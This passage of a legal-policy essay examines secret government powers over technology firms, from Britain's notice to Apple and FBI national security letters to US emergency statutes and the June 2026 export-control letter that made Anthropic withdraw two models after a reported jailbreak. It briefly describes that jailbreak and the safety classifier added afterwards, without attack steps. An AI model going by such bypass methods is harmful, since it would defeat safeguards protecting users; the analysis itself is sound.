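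Meanwhile, the American government pressed Britain to back down. President Trump compared the demand to something "you hear about with China". On August 19, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a second notice in September, this time aimed only at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim that October because of a "change of circumstances", and Apple filed a new one in July 2026. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that outsiders could not be sure which notices the government had issued or withdrawn.

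Throughout this, ministers would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. They have a reason to apply that policy consistently, because if they denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, their silence would confirm the true ones. In February 2026 the British information regulator accepted the policy in this case and let the Home Office refuse to say whether it held information about the reported notice, as ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) records.

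Nine months later the tribunal rejected it. In their judgment of November 19, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recounted the newspaper reports and a letter from two members of the US Congress, which said Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general, but not Congress. According to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorized the briefings to British newspapers. They also noted that anyone could get the answer by asking Google's chatbot.

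The government's evidence was thin. Its witness said that leak inquiries had identified no government source, but gave no details of those inquiries. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) adds that the government produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had caused any damage. According to Keenan and Basri, the case was the first in which a British court publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

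The victory was limited because the notice's text is still secret and nobody has yet ruled on whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, more than two years after the first notice. Martin (2026) points out in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the government could withdraw the notice or settle before then. After the ruling, a government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies.

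In one of its five grounds of challenge, Apple asks whether ministers can use this power to regulate the security a firm offers its customers. If they can, a secret notice can determine part of a product's design. Cloud storage already falls within the Act's broad definition of a telecommunications service, and a chatbot might too, though no public ruling has tested that.

### National security letters

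The FBI uses national security letters to demand customer records from phone companies, internet providers and banks without a judge's approval. Most of the letters forbid the recipient to tell anyone. This power is narrower than the British one because it covers only records that a company already has, but the FBI uses it far more often. The Justice Department's inspector general counted more than 140,000 requests from 2003 through 2005, and only a handful of recipients ever sued.

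Nicholas Merrill, the owner of a small internet company in New York, received an FBI letter in 2004 and challenged it in court as "John Doe". A federal judge ruled for him that year, and Congress then amended the law. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that if a recipient objects to a gag, the government must go to court and give good reasons for it. Merrill was allowed to identify himself in 2010 but could not reveal what the FBI had asked for until November 2015.

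The public then learned that the FBI had interpreted "electronic communication transactional records" to include a customer's web browsing history. A gag order on one businessman had helped keep this legal interpretation secret for eleven years.

The USA Freedom Act of 2015 wrote the appeals court's procedure into law and made the FBI review old gags. It also let companies publish how many letters they receive, in broad ranges. Two companies, CREDO Mobile and Cloudflare, argued that the amended gag provisions still violated freedom of speech, but a federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld them in 2017. An American company can therefore make the government justify a particular gag, but it is unlikely to get the law itself struck down.

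### Why some orders stayed secret longer

The Apple notice leaked within weeks, but the section 94 collection stayed hidden for about 17 years, probably in large part because fewer people knew about it. Under section 94, ministers dealt with a few companies that had no reason to involve anyone else. The Apple case involved people in Washington as well as London, some of whom objected to the order and had little to fear from British secrecy law.

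British iPhone owners could also see that a setting had disappeared, whereas phone customers couldn't see that their records were being copied. Apple withdrew the setting two weeks after the Post's story, so the change can't have caused the leak, but it did make the story very hard to dismiss. If Apple had instead quietly built the access the government reportedly wanted, users would have seen no change.

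Legal challenges by companies seem to work more slowly. Merrill did not have many insiders supporting him or a missing feature to point to, and his lawsuit took eleven years to make the contents of one letter public. Apple is one of the richest companies in the world, and official confirmation still took 22 months. But without these lawsuits, the public might have had no official confirmation at all.

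Users could notice some orders to an AI laboratory but not others. If the government made a developer remove an ability that millions of people already used, they would notice within hours, as they did with Apple. They would not miss an ability removed before release, as in the invented case. The laboratory's own staff would be most likely to notice, and how many of them learned the real reason for the delay would depend on the order's wording.

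## Emergency statutes and how far they reach AI

A president who wants firmer legal authority than a private request provides can declare a national emergency. The Brennan Center has counted well over a hundred statutory powers that become available this way. The main powers of the Defense Production Act are not among them, because they need no declared emergency. Two of the emergency statutes come closest to AI, one covering transactions with foreigners and the other covering communications networks.

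### What a president has to publish

The U.S. *National Emergencies Act* (1976) sets the procedure for using emergency powers. The president must proclaim an emergency, send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register. Officials can use emergency powers only after the president names the provisions of law they will rely on, either in the proclamation or in a published executive order. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it in the preceding 90 days.

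Congress can end an emergency sooner by joint resolution, which the Act puts on a fast track. A committee normally has 15 days to report the resolution, and the full chamber votes within three days after that. But the president can veto it, so opponents of an emergency usually need two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared to build a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. Each chamber is also supposed to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* interprets this to mean that a vote would be held in every such period, but Congress has rarely held one.

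Orders issued during an emergency are easier to hide than the emergency itself. The president must keep an index of "significant orders" and promptly send the orders to Congress, but may do so "under means to assure confidentiality where appropriate". The Act defines neither "significant" nor "appropriate". The public would know that an emergency existed and which statute the president had invoked, but only a few members of Congress might know what officials had told a laboratory to do. The president must also report the government's emergency spending every six months, but an order to a private company costs the government almost nothing, so these reports would reveal little about it.

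Even the public steps may be complete before a shock arrives. President Obama declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad on April 1, 2015, and the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended it for another year. If foreign hackers copied a model's weights, officials could decide in a classified memo that the theft fell under the 2015 emergency. The U.S. Code requires a new declaration for any "new threat", but the government's own lawyers would be the first to decide whether a threat was new. So far presidents have expanded the cyber emergency openly, through published executive orders and reports to Congress such as the White House's *House Document 119-13*.

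### Transactions with a foreign interest

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. It applies once the president has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. That wording would easily cover the foreign theft of an American model, but it would be hard to apply to a dangerous ability that American researchers found in one.

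The president may then act on property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest". The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* permits actions ranging from "investigate" and "regulate" to "direct and compel" and "prohibit". The president can take them "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", so a letter to a single company may be enough. Officials must report to Congress on what they are doing and why, but the statute does not require them to publish either the letter or the report.

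Several provisions of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) encourage companies to comply quietly. A company that follows an instruction in good faith is immune from lawsuits over it, so a customer who lost access to a model would have little recourse. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. If the company sues, the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone. But IEEPA has no gag clause like the one for national security letters, so a laboratory could tell its customers what had happened unless the instruction was classified or officials found another basis for demanding silence.

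Under IEEPA the president also may not regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials", whatever the format. The statute's examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news feeds. This exception does not cover material that export law already controls on certain security grounds, or disclosures that the espionage laws forbid.

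Presidents have already used IEEPA to regulate rented computing. The day before he left office in 2021, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984*, which instructed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order also let the department bar some foreign accounts. In 2024 the department published its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, which added a duty to report large AI training runs by foreigners. That duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

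The 2021 order required public comment on the rules and a delay of at least 180 days before any foreign account was barred. It also authorized the commerce secretary to "employ all powers granted to the President by IEEPA" needed to carry out the order. If OLC still believes a president can waive an executive order without announcing it, cloud providers can't count on the delay.

Suppose a Brazilian company rents 50,000 chips in a Texas data center to train a model. The Commerce Department considered a similar case, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. The rental contract plainly involves a foreign interest, so the president could prohibit it to deal with a declared threat. The exception for information probably wouldn't protect the contract, because the company is renting machines.

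If an American laboratory were training its own model on the same chips, the government would have to find a foreign interest, which might be easy. A foreign bank may have financed the building, or a foreign investor may own shares in the laboratory, as Japan's SoftBank does in OpenAI. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Chicago let the government freeze an American charity's assets partly because foreigners stood to benefit from them. A secret opinion could extend this reasoning so that a single foreign shareholder was enough to give the president power over the whole training run. That would be an enormous extension, since most large American companies have foreign shareholders.

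When a model is served online, the foreign interest is easier to show, but the exception for information is a bigger obstacle. A customer in Berlin who pays for a model's answers is a party to the transaction, and American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, the answers are mostly text. Largely for this reason, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers IEEPA an even weaker basis than export law for the June 2026 order to Anthropic. The essay adds that the Treasury office that runs sanctions has no direct equivalent of the Commerce Department's letters imposing a license requirement on one company. That objection seems less serious, because IEEPA itself allows "instructions".

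Even a valid order would most naturally cut off foreign customers. To change the version Americans use, the government would have to rely on the words "direct and compel" and on a very broad reading of foreign interest.

### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The government relied on the statute's power to "regulate" importation. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that that power does not include a power to tax. They noted that no president had found such a power in the statute in its half century.

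An AI developer could cite the case, but only three justices supported the part that would help it most. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, wrote that a president who claims an extraordinary power must show clear authorization from Congress, even under an emergency statute. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case. The majority also described IEEPA's verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An AI company with customers abroad fits that description well. A ban on serving them would rest on the word "prohibit", which, unlike "tariff", appears in the statute.

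The tariffs are partial evidence for premise 1. The government read an old statute more broadly than its predecessors had, but a long-running trade deficit is hardly a sudden shock. The case also shows how long a contested reading can last even when it is public. Importers knew what they were paying and could sue within months. Lower courts ruled for them but paused their own decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026, about a year after the first of them. If a laboratory took a year to win its case, its model might already be obsolete.

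### Wires, networks and data centers

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take over or close communications facilities, under conditions that depend on the technology.

| Part of section 706 | Condition | What the president may do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Carriers, such as phone companies | The United States is at war | Give chosen communications priority |
| (c) Radio | The president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a disaster or "other national emergency", or acts to preserve neutrality | Suspend rules, close stations, or let a department use or control them |
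| (d) Wires | The president proclaims a "state or threat of war" | Do the same to wire facilities, until six months after the war or threat ends at the latest |

Data centers communicate mainly by cable, so the wire provision matters most for AI. The 2015 cyber emergency would not activate it, because the president would have to proclaim at least a threat of war. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) warns that the Act does not define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that would restrain a president. A proclamation is almost by definition public, but officials could more easily keep secret their interpretation of what counts as a wire facility.

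Whether the president's emergency powers under the Communications Act reach the internet is disputed, and no court has settled the matter. The definition in the FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934) covers the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, and all "facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to it. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* takes this to include internet networks. So did a 2010 Senate committee report, quoted in Rep. Eshoo's office's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, which concluded that a president could "shut a network down". The committee's senators had a reason to favor this view, because critics were accusing them of creating an internet "kill switch". Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* (2013) recounts that the bill's sponsors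 began to argue that the president already had one. Laura West argues that most scholars accepted the broad reading too hastily, and considers existing law "wholly inadequate" for isolating computers or networks during a massive cyberattack.

The broad reading looks weak for a training cluster. The machines exchange huge amounts of data by cable, but mostly with each other. The cables are more naturally seen as incidental to the computing, though a lawyer could argue that the exchange is a transmission of signals and the building a facility incidental to it. The surveillance court's section 702 ruling on a cloud data center supports the narrower reading, although it concerned a different statute.

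A model served online fits better, because its prompts and answers all travel by wire. The same is true of traffic to and from a bank's website, though, so this reading would give the president control over much of the economy.

Users would notice within minutes if the government closed the service. The power to let a department "use or control" the facility while its staff keep it running is more useful for covert redirection. But using that power leaves a record in Congress, because the president must calculate fair compensation and certify the amount for Congress to appropriate. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more.

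An ordinary national emergency can activate the radio provision, but since 1951 its power to close or control devices has covered only radio stations and equipment that could serve as a navigational aid more than five miles away. Officials might be tempted to apply it to servers despite this limit, because it refers to devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", which a very literal reader could say includes any server.

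### Do emergency powers shrink back?

The best-known argument that emergency powers do not fully recede after a crisis comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs. *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) traces the growth of the US government from the depression of the 1890s through the world wars, the Great Depression and the Cold War. Higgs found that the government typically grew sharply in a crisis and then shrank, but remained larger than it would otherwise have been. Budgets could fall while court precedents, agencies and the public's tolerance for intervention survived. The exception was the 1890s, when President Grover Cleveland's administration largely refused to expand its economic role. Higgs concluded that a crisis enlarges government only when the prevailing ideology allows it.

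The history of IEEPA fits this argument. Congress passed its predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act, in 1917 for the First World War. In March 1933, in peacetime, President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close the country's banks, and Congress approved his action three days later. The Nixon administration used it to defend a 1971 import surcharge, but only after an importer sued. Congress wrote IEEPA in 1977 to restrain such peacetime uses, and in 2025 President Trump used it to impose much larger tariffs.

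Higgs chose his episodes from a single country, whereas the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared constitutions across many countries by how easily governments can declare an emergency and how much power they gain from it. About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. Their paper *Emergencies: On the misuse of government powers* (2022) examined deaths from natural disasters and found that, after adjusting for severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this, and they thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. This is plausible, but death tolls are very indirect evidence of it.

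Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney tested the political effects more directly in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), using data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Part of the reason may be that countries whose democracy is already in trouble are more likely to declare an emergency. Both studies concern emergency powers in general, not secret readings of old statutes. They make it more believable that governments seek power in a crisis, but they can't show how often lawyers provide it by reinterpreting existing laws.

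Emergency powers sometimes end. During the First World War, Congress let the president take control of telephone and telegraph systems. A committee report on the bill that became section 706(d) noted that this authority was no longer in force. Congress restored it in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor, and in 1947 declared the Second World War over for the purposes of section 706. The National Emergencies Act ended, after two years, the powers that presidents still held under old emergencies, including Roosevelt's from 1933. In April 2023, President Biden signed a joint resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency. President Trump revoked the emergency behind the Syria sanctions on June 30, 2025, as Miller & Chevalier report.

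All of these were public emergencies or public statutes, so legislators knew what there was to end. The 2015 cyber emergency will lapse on April 1, 2027, unless the president publishes another notice. A secret opinion applying IEEPA to AI models, however, would need no annual renewal and would remain in OLC's files for the next emergency.

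## Export law and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict which American technology goes abroad, even without a declared emergency. The department can use this power against a single company by private letter. It sent such a letter to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, and within five hours the company switched off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide. This is the most direct evidence so far on premise 3, that officials can interpret existing powers to cover frontier AI, although no court ruled on whether that interpretation was correct.

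### Items, exports and foreign persons

The Act applies to "items", which can be commodities, software or technology. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Chapter 58—Export Control Reform* (2019) defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item", whether or not it is written down. An engineer's spoken explanation of how to cast a turbine blade can therefore be technology.

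The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an item subject to the regulations needs a license depends on its place on the BIS control list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. The regulations exclude some material, including software that is already widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review considers it plausible that Anthropic could rely on this exclusion. That seems difficult, because the company sells access to its models without handing over the weights.

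Sending an item out of the United States by any means, including electronically, is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is also an export, known as a deemed export. If an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled design file in San Francisco, that counts as an export to India. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign, wherever they were born.

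The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 explicitly extended export controls to AI model weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and announced plans in May 2025 to rescind it. When Anthropic released its new models in June 2026, no published rule required a license for them.

### How a letter can replace a rule

American agencies usually create new requirements by publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. But the export statute also lets the Commerce Department inform people "individually by specific notice" that they need a license. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this by sending a single company an is-informed letter, which immediately requires a license for the exports it names. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal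 Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government does not make the letters public, though broader public restrictions often follow them.

Two provisions of the Act make such a letter hard to contest or even to see. The first, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, exempts almost everything done under the Act from the central parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. Those parts require public notice and comment on new rules and let courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions, which in practice are often decisions the agency failed to explain. A company can still argue that an export order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution, but it can't rely on the usual complaint that the agency changed its mind without giving reasons.

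The second provision requires the department to withhold information that it receives in connection with license applications, enforcement and "other operations" under the Act, unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This information is exempt from FOIA. The clause mentions licenses and license applications but not is-informed letters, which the government writes rather than receives, so a requester could argue that it doesn't cover them. The government would presumably reply that a letter is part of its "other operations".

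This clause restricts the government and does not forbid a company from publishing a letter it has received. It also guarantees Congress access, but only if the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee asks. The committee must then keep confidential submissions secret unless the full committee decides secrecy is against the national interest.

Other parts of the Act favor openness. Congress declared that the export control system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and it instructed the secretary to keep the public "appropriately apprised" of changes in policy. A secret decision to treat remote use of a model as an export would be hard to reconcile with that instruction. But the word "appropriately" gives the secretary a lot of discretion, and the exemption from ordinary court review makes the duty difficult to enforce.

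### From the jailbreak to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with added systems that detect and block dangerous requests. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Axios cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable release several times and that the government had not objected.

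On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that its researchers had found in Fable 5. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

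The two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been available. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports an official's claim that the company had described him as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said the company had responded in 15 minutes.

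The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The letter's terms did not cover American customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

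Talks continued almost daily for the next two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

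Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a small AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. Anthropic found that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, a large allocation of computing power for government testing, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. The government had therefore influenced how a commercial product worked as well as when people could buy it, although Anthropic announced the change to the product publicly.

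Anthropic's freedom to sell the models also depended on its promises to the government. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the final letter cited the company's commitment to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic did not meet its obligations or if circumstances changed. Through these terms, a short-lived order covering two models gave the government continuing influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built.

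### Was there a real danger?

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He did not set out the facts behind this. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, later said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior official told Politico that the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort".

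Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry.

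After more testing, Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

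Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But it named the models it had tested, so outsiders with access to Amazon's report could have checked the comparison. Anthropic's results don't fully answer the government's worry. If Fable 5 had Mythos-level abilities behind its safeguards, officials could reasonably see a minor bypass as a sign that someone might find a worse one. The government would have had a stronger case if it had published evidence of that risk.

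### An interim control with no first step

One of the two legal grounds for the June 12 letter was section 4817(b)(1) of the export statute, under which the department controls emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The statute seems to let officials restrict a technology by letter while they write the permanent rule, once they have identified it publicly. The text reproduced by LegalFix authorizes "interim controls", such as telling a person that an export needs a license. This describes an is-informed letter almost exactly. But the controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires a notice and comment period as part of the identification.

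Anthropic's models had been on sale for three days, which left no time for public comment. The department could answer that Congress provided interim controls for urgent cases, and that a dangerous capability can spread long before a comment period ends. This is a good practical argument for a faster procedure, but the statute's wording still ties even an interim control to the earlier identification. Unless a previous identification covered models like these, the first ground looks weak.

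### Military intelligence and a worldwide ban

The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, does not require public identification. BIS may tell a company that it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end user" or be used for military intelligence. The rule covers a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

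A foreign intelligence service could plausibly want a model that finds unknown software flaws. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports gave this concern a factual basis. But Lutnick used a rule about Chinese and Russian spies to restrict every foreign person in every country, including, for example, a dentist in Toronto. Mayer Brown calls this "without precedent".

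The government could defend the wider ban as a precaution. Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries, so an order limited to those countries would have added little, and a Russian officer could perhaps open an account through a company in Canada. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) argues that a blanket ban would need this kind of justification, which depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards work. But the same reasoning could extend to many other products sold online, since foreign spies can use false names to buy those too. If the risk of evasion is enough to justify a wider ban, the regulation's list of countries no longer limits the government very much.

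### What exactly did Anthropic export?

Both grounds also require an item that export law controls and a transaction that counts as an export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former Justice Department adviser, considers three things the government might have been controlling.

Export law covers the weights most easily, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needed to fix the jailbreak.

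The government could also treat the model's answers as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use something that export law already controls, such as certain hacking tools. This resembles the reading of "technical data" in the invented case. Customers receive the answers, so there is less doubt that a transfer occurs. But most answers have nothing to do with hacking. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter named the two models without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. Mayer Brown also notes that the letter did not identify any item for which the models were necessary.

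The remaining theory, that access is itself an export, is the broadest and best matches the letter. Under it, a person in Berlin who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export of the model, even though the model stays in an American data center and only text crosses the border.

For years, however, BIS had told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. It took this position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Cloud companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Similarly, under a 2016 rule, merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it, because such access does not reveal the technology. A company lawyer who checked the website on June 11 would have had good reason to think that Anthropic needed no license.

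The government's best reply is to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A foreign laboratory that asks millions of questions can copy some of a model's abilities without ever seeing its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Access on that scale begins to resemble a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes the object code that computers run, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also seems a better argument for limiting bulk use than for cutting off someone who asks a single question.

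In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would close this gap by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because one chamber cannot settle what an existing law means, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt. BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence against the June order.

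IEEPA's exception for informational materials is another obstacle. Harvard Law Review treats it as a limit that the export regulations lack, but section 4813(b) of the export statute applies it to them. Because the exception does not cover material that export law already controls on certain security grounds, a court would have to decide whether a model, or its answers, was subject to such a control before Lutnick sent his letter.

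### Questions in Congress and a lawsuit that ended early

On June 18, House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, raised most of these problems with Lutnick. They sent him twelve questions, which Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the public process in section 4817, what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, whether other companies' models had the same capability, and who could decide to restore access and on what criteria. The last question was whether the department had sent similar letters to any other developer, or intended to. They asked for answers by June 26 and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary.

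Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required for an is-informed letter (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary license application, by contrast, also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

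Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to throw out the order. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its product on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. Among other claims, it argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the export statute and that the models were informational materials. Anthropic was not a party to the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*.

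No court ruled on the government's reading of the law. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 eight days after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the lawsuit had been about whether an agency could shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still open, so the department can use the same theory again, and a future customer would have to bring a new lawsuit to challenge it.

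For premise 3, this means officials can in practice apply an existing power to a frontier model, whether or not the law supports them. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. Most companies would probably do the same, because disobeying would risk criminal penalties and a legal argument might take months.

### What the public could and could not see

The order was secret for only a few hours, until Anthropic announced it that evening and described its effect. Reuters had seen a copy by Monday, June 15, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day, so outsiders could read both legal grounds within four days. The later letters also reached reporters quickly, and Lutnick announced the final withdrawal on X.

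In the letter, Lutnick cited a statute and a regulation, but he did not explain why access to a model is an export or why the bureau's three advisory opinions no longer applied. The public learned the government's legal conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. Government lawyers may have written a careful memo on these points, or nobody may have written anything.

Most of the evidence was hidden too. Anthropic said on the first day that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The public learned about Amazon's report through Anthropic, Moussouris and unnamed sources, who each chose what to describe. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the two sides settled through private letters, without a published standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government's concerns. Other developers therefore couldn't learn from the episode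 how strong their safeguards had to be.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether other developers have received similar letters. An administration official told Axios in June that no other model reached the level of Mythos, which suggests that no other developer had received one by then. The official also said that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. Other companies have since released stronger models, so the June statement is weak evidence of the department's later actions.

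### If the model had not been released

If Lutnick had sent the same letter in May, before Anthropic announced a launch date, no customer would have lost anything. Legion would have had no reason to sue, and reporters would have had no sudden shutdown to investigate.

Anthropic's foreign employees would still have noticed, because if access is an export, those testing the model would have had to stop at once. But the department could have avoided this by exempting them from the start, as it did for Mythos 5 on June 26. Then only a few executives and lawyers at the company might have needed to read the letter.

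They would have been free to publish the letter unless the government had classified it or found some other basis for requiring silence. In June, Anthropic had to give hundreds of millions of users some explanation, but a company that has not yet promised anyone a product has less reason to speak. Announcing the letter would tell customers that the government considered the company's next model dangerous, and it would annoy the officials who decide on its license.

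The need to inform investors might have made the matter public. In August 2022 the chipmaker Nvidia told its shareholders that the government had imposed a new license requirement on its sales of advanced AI chips to China. But Nvidia was losing sales of existing products, and a short delay to an unannounced model might not be important enough to disclose. A company could also mention the general risk of export controls in a securities filing without revealing that it had already received a letter.

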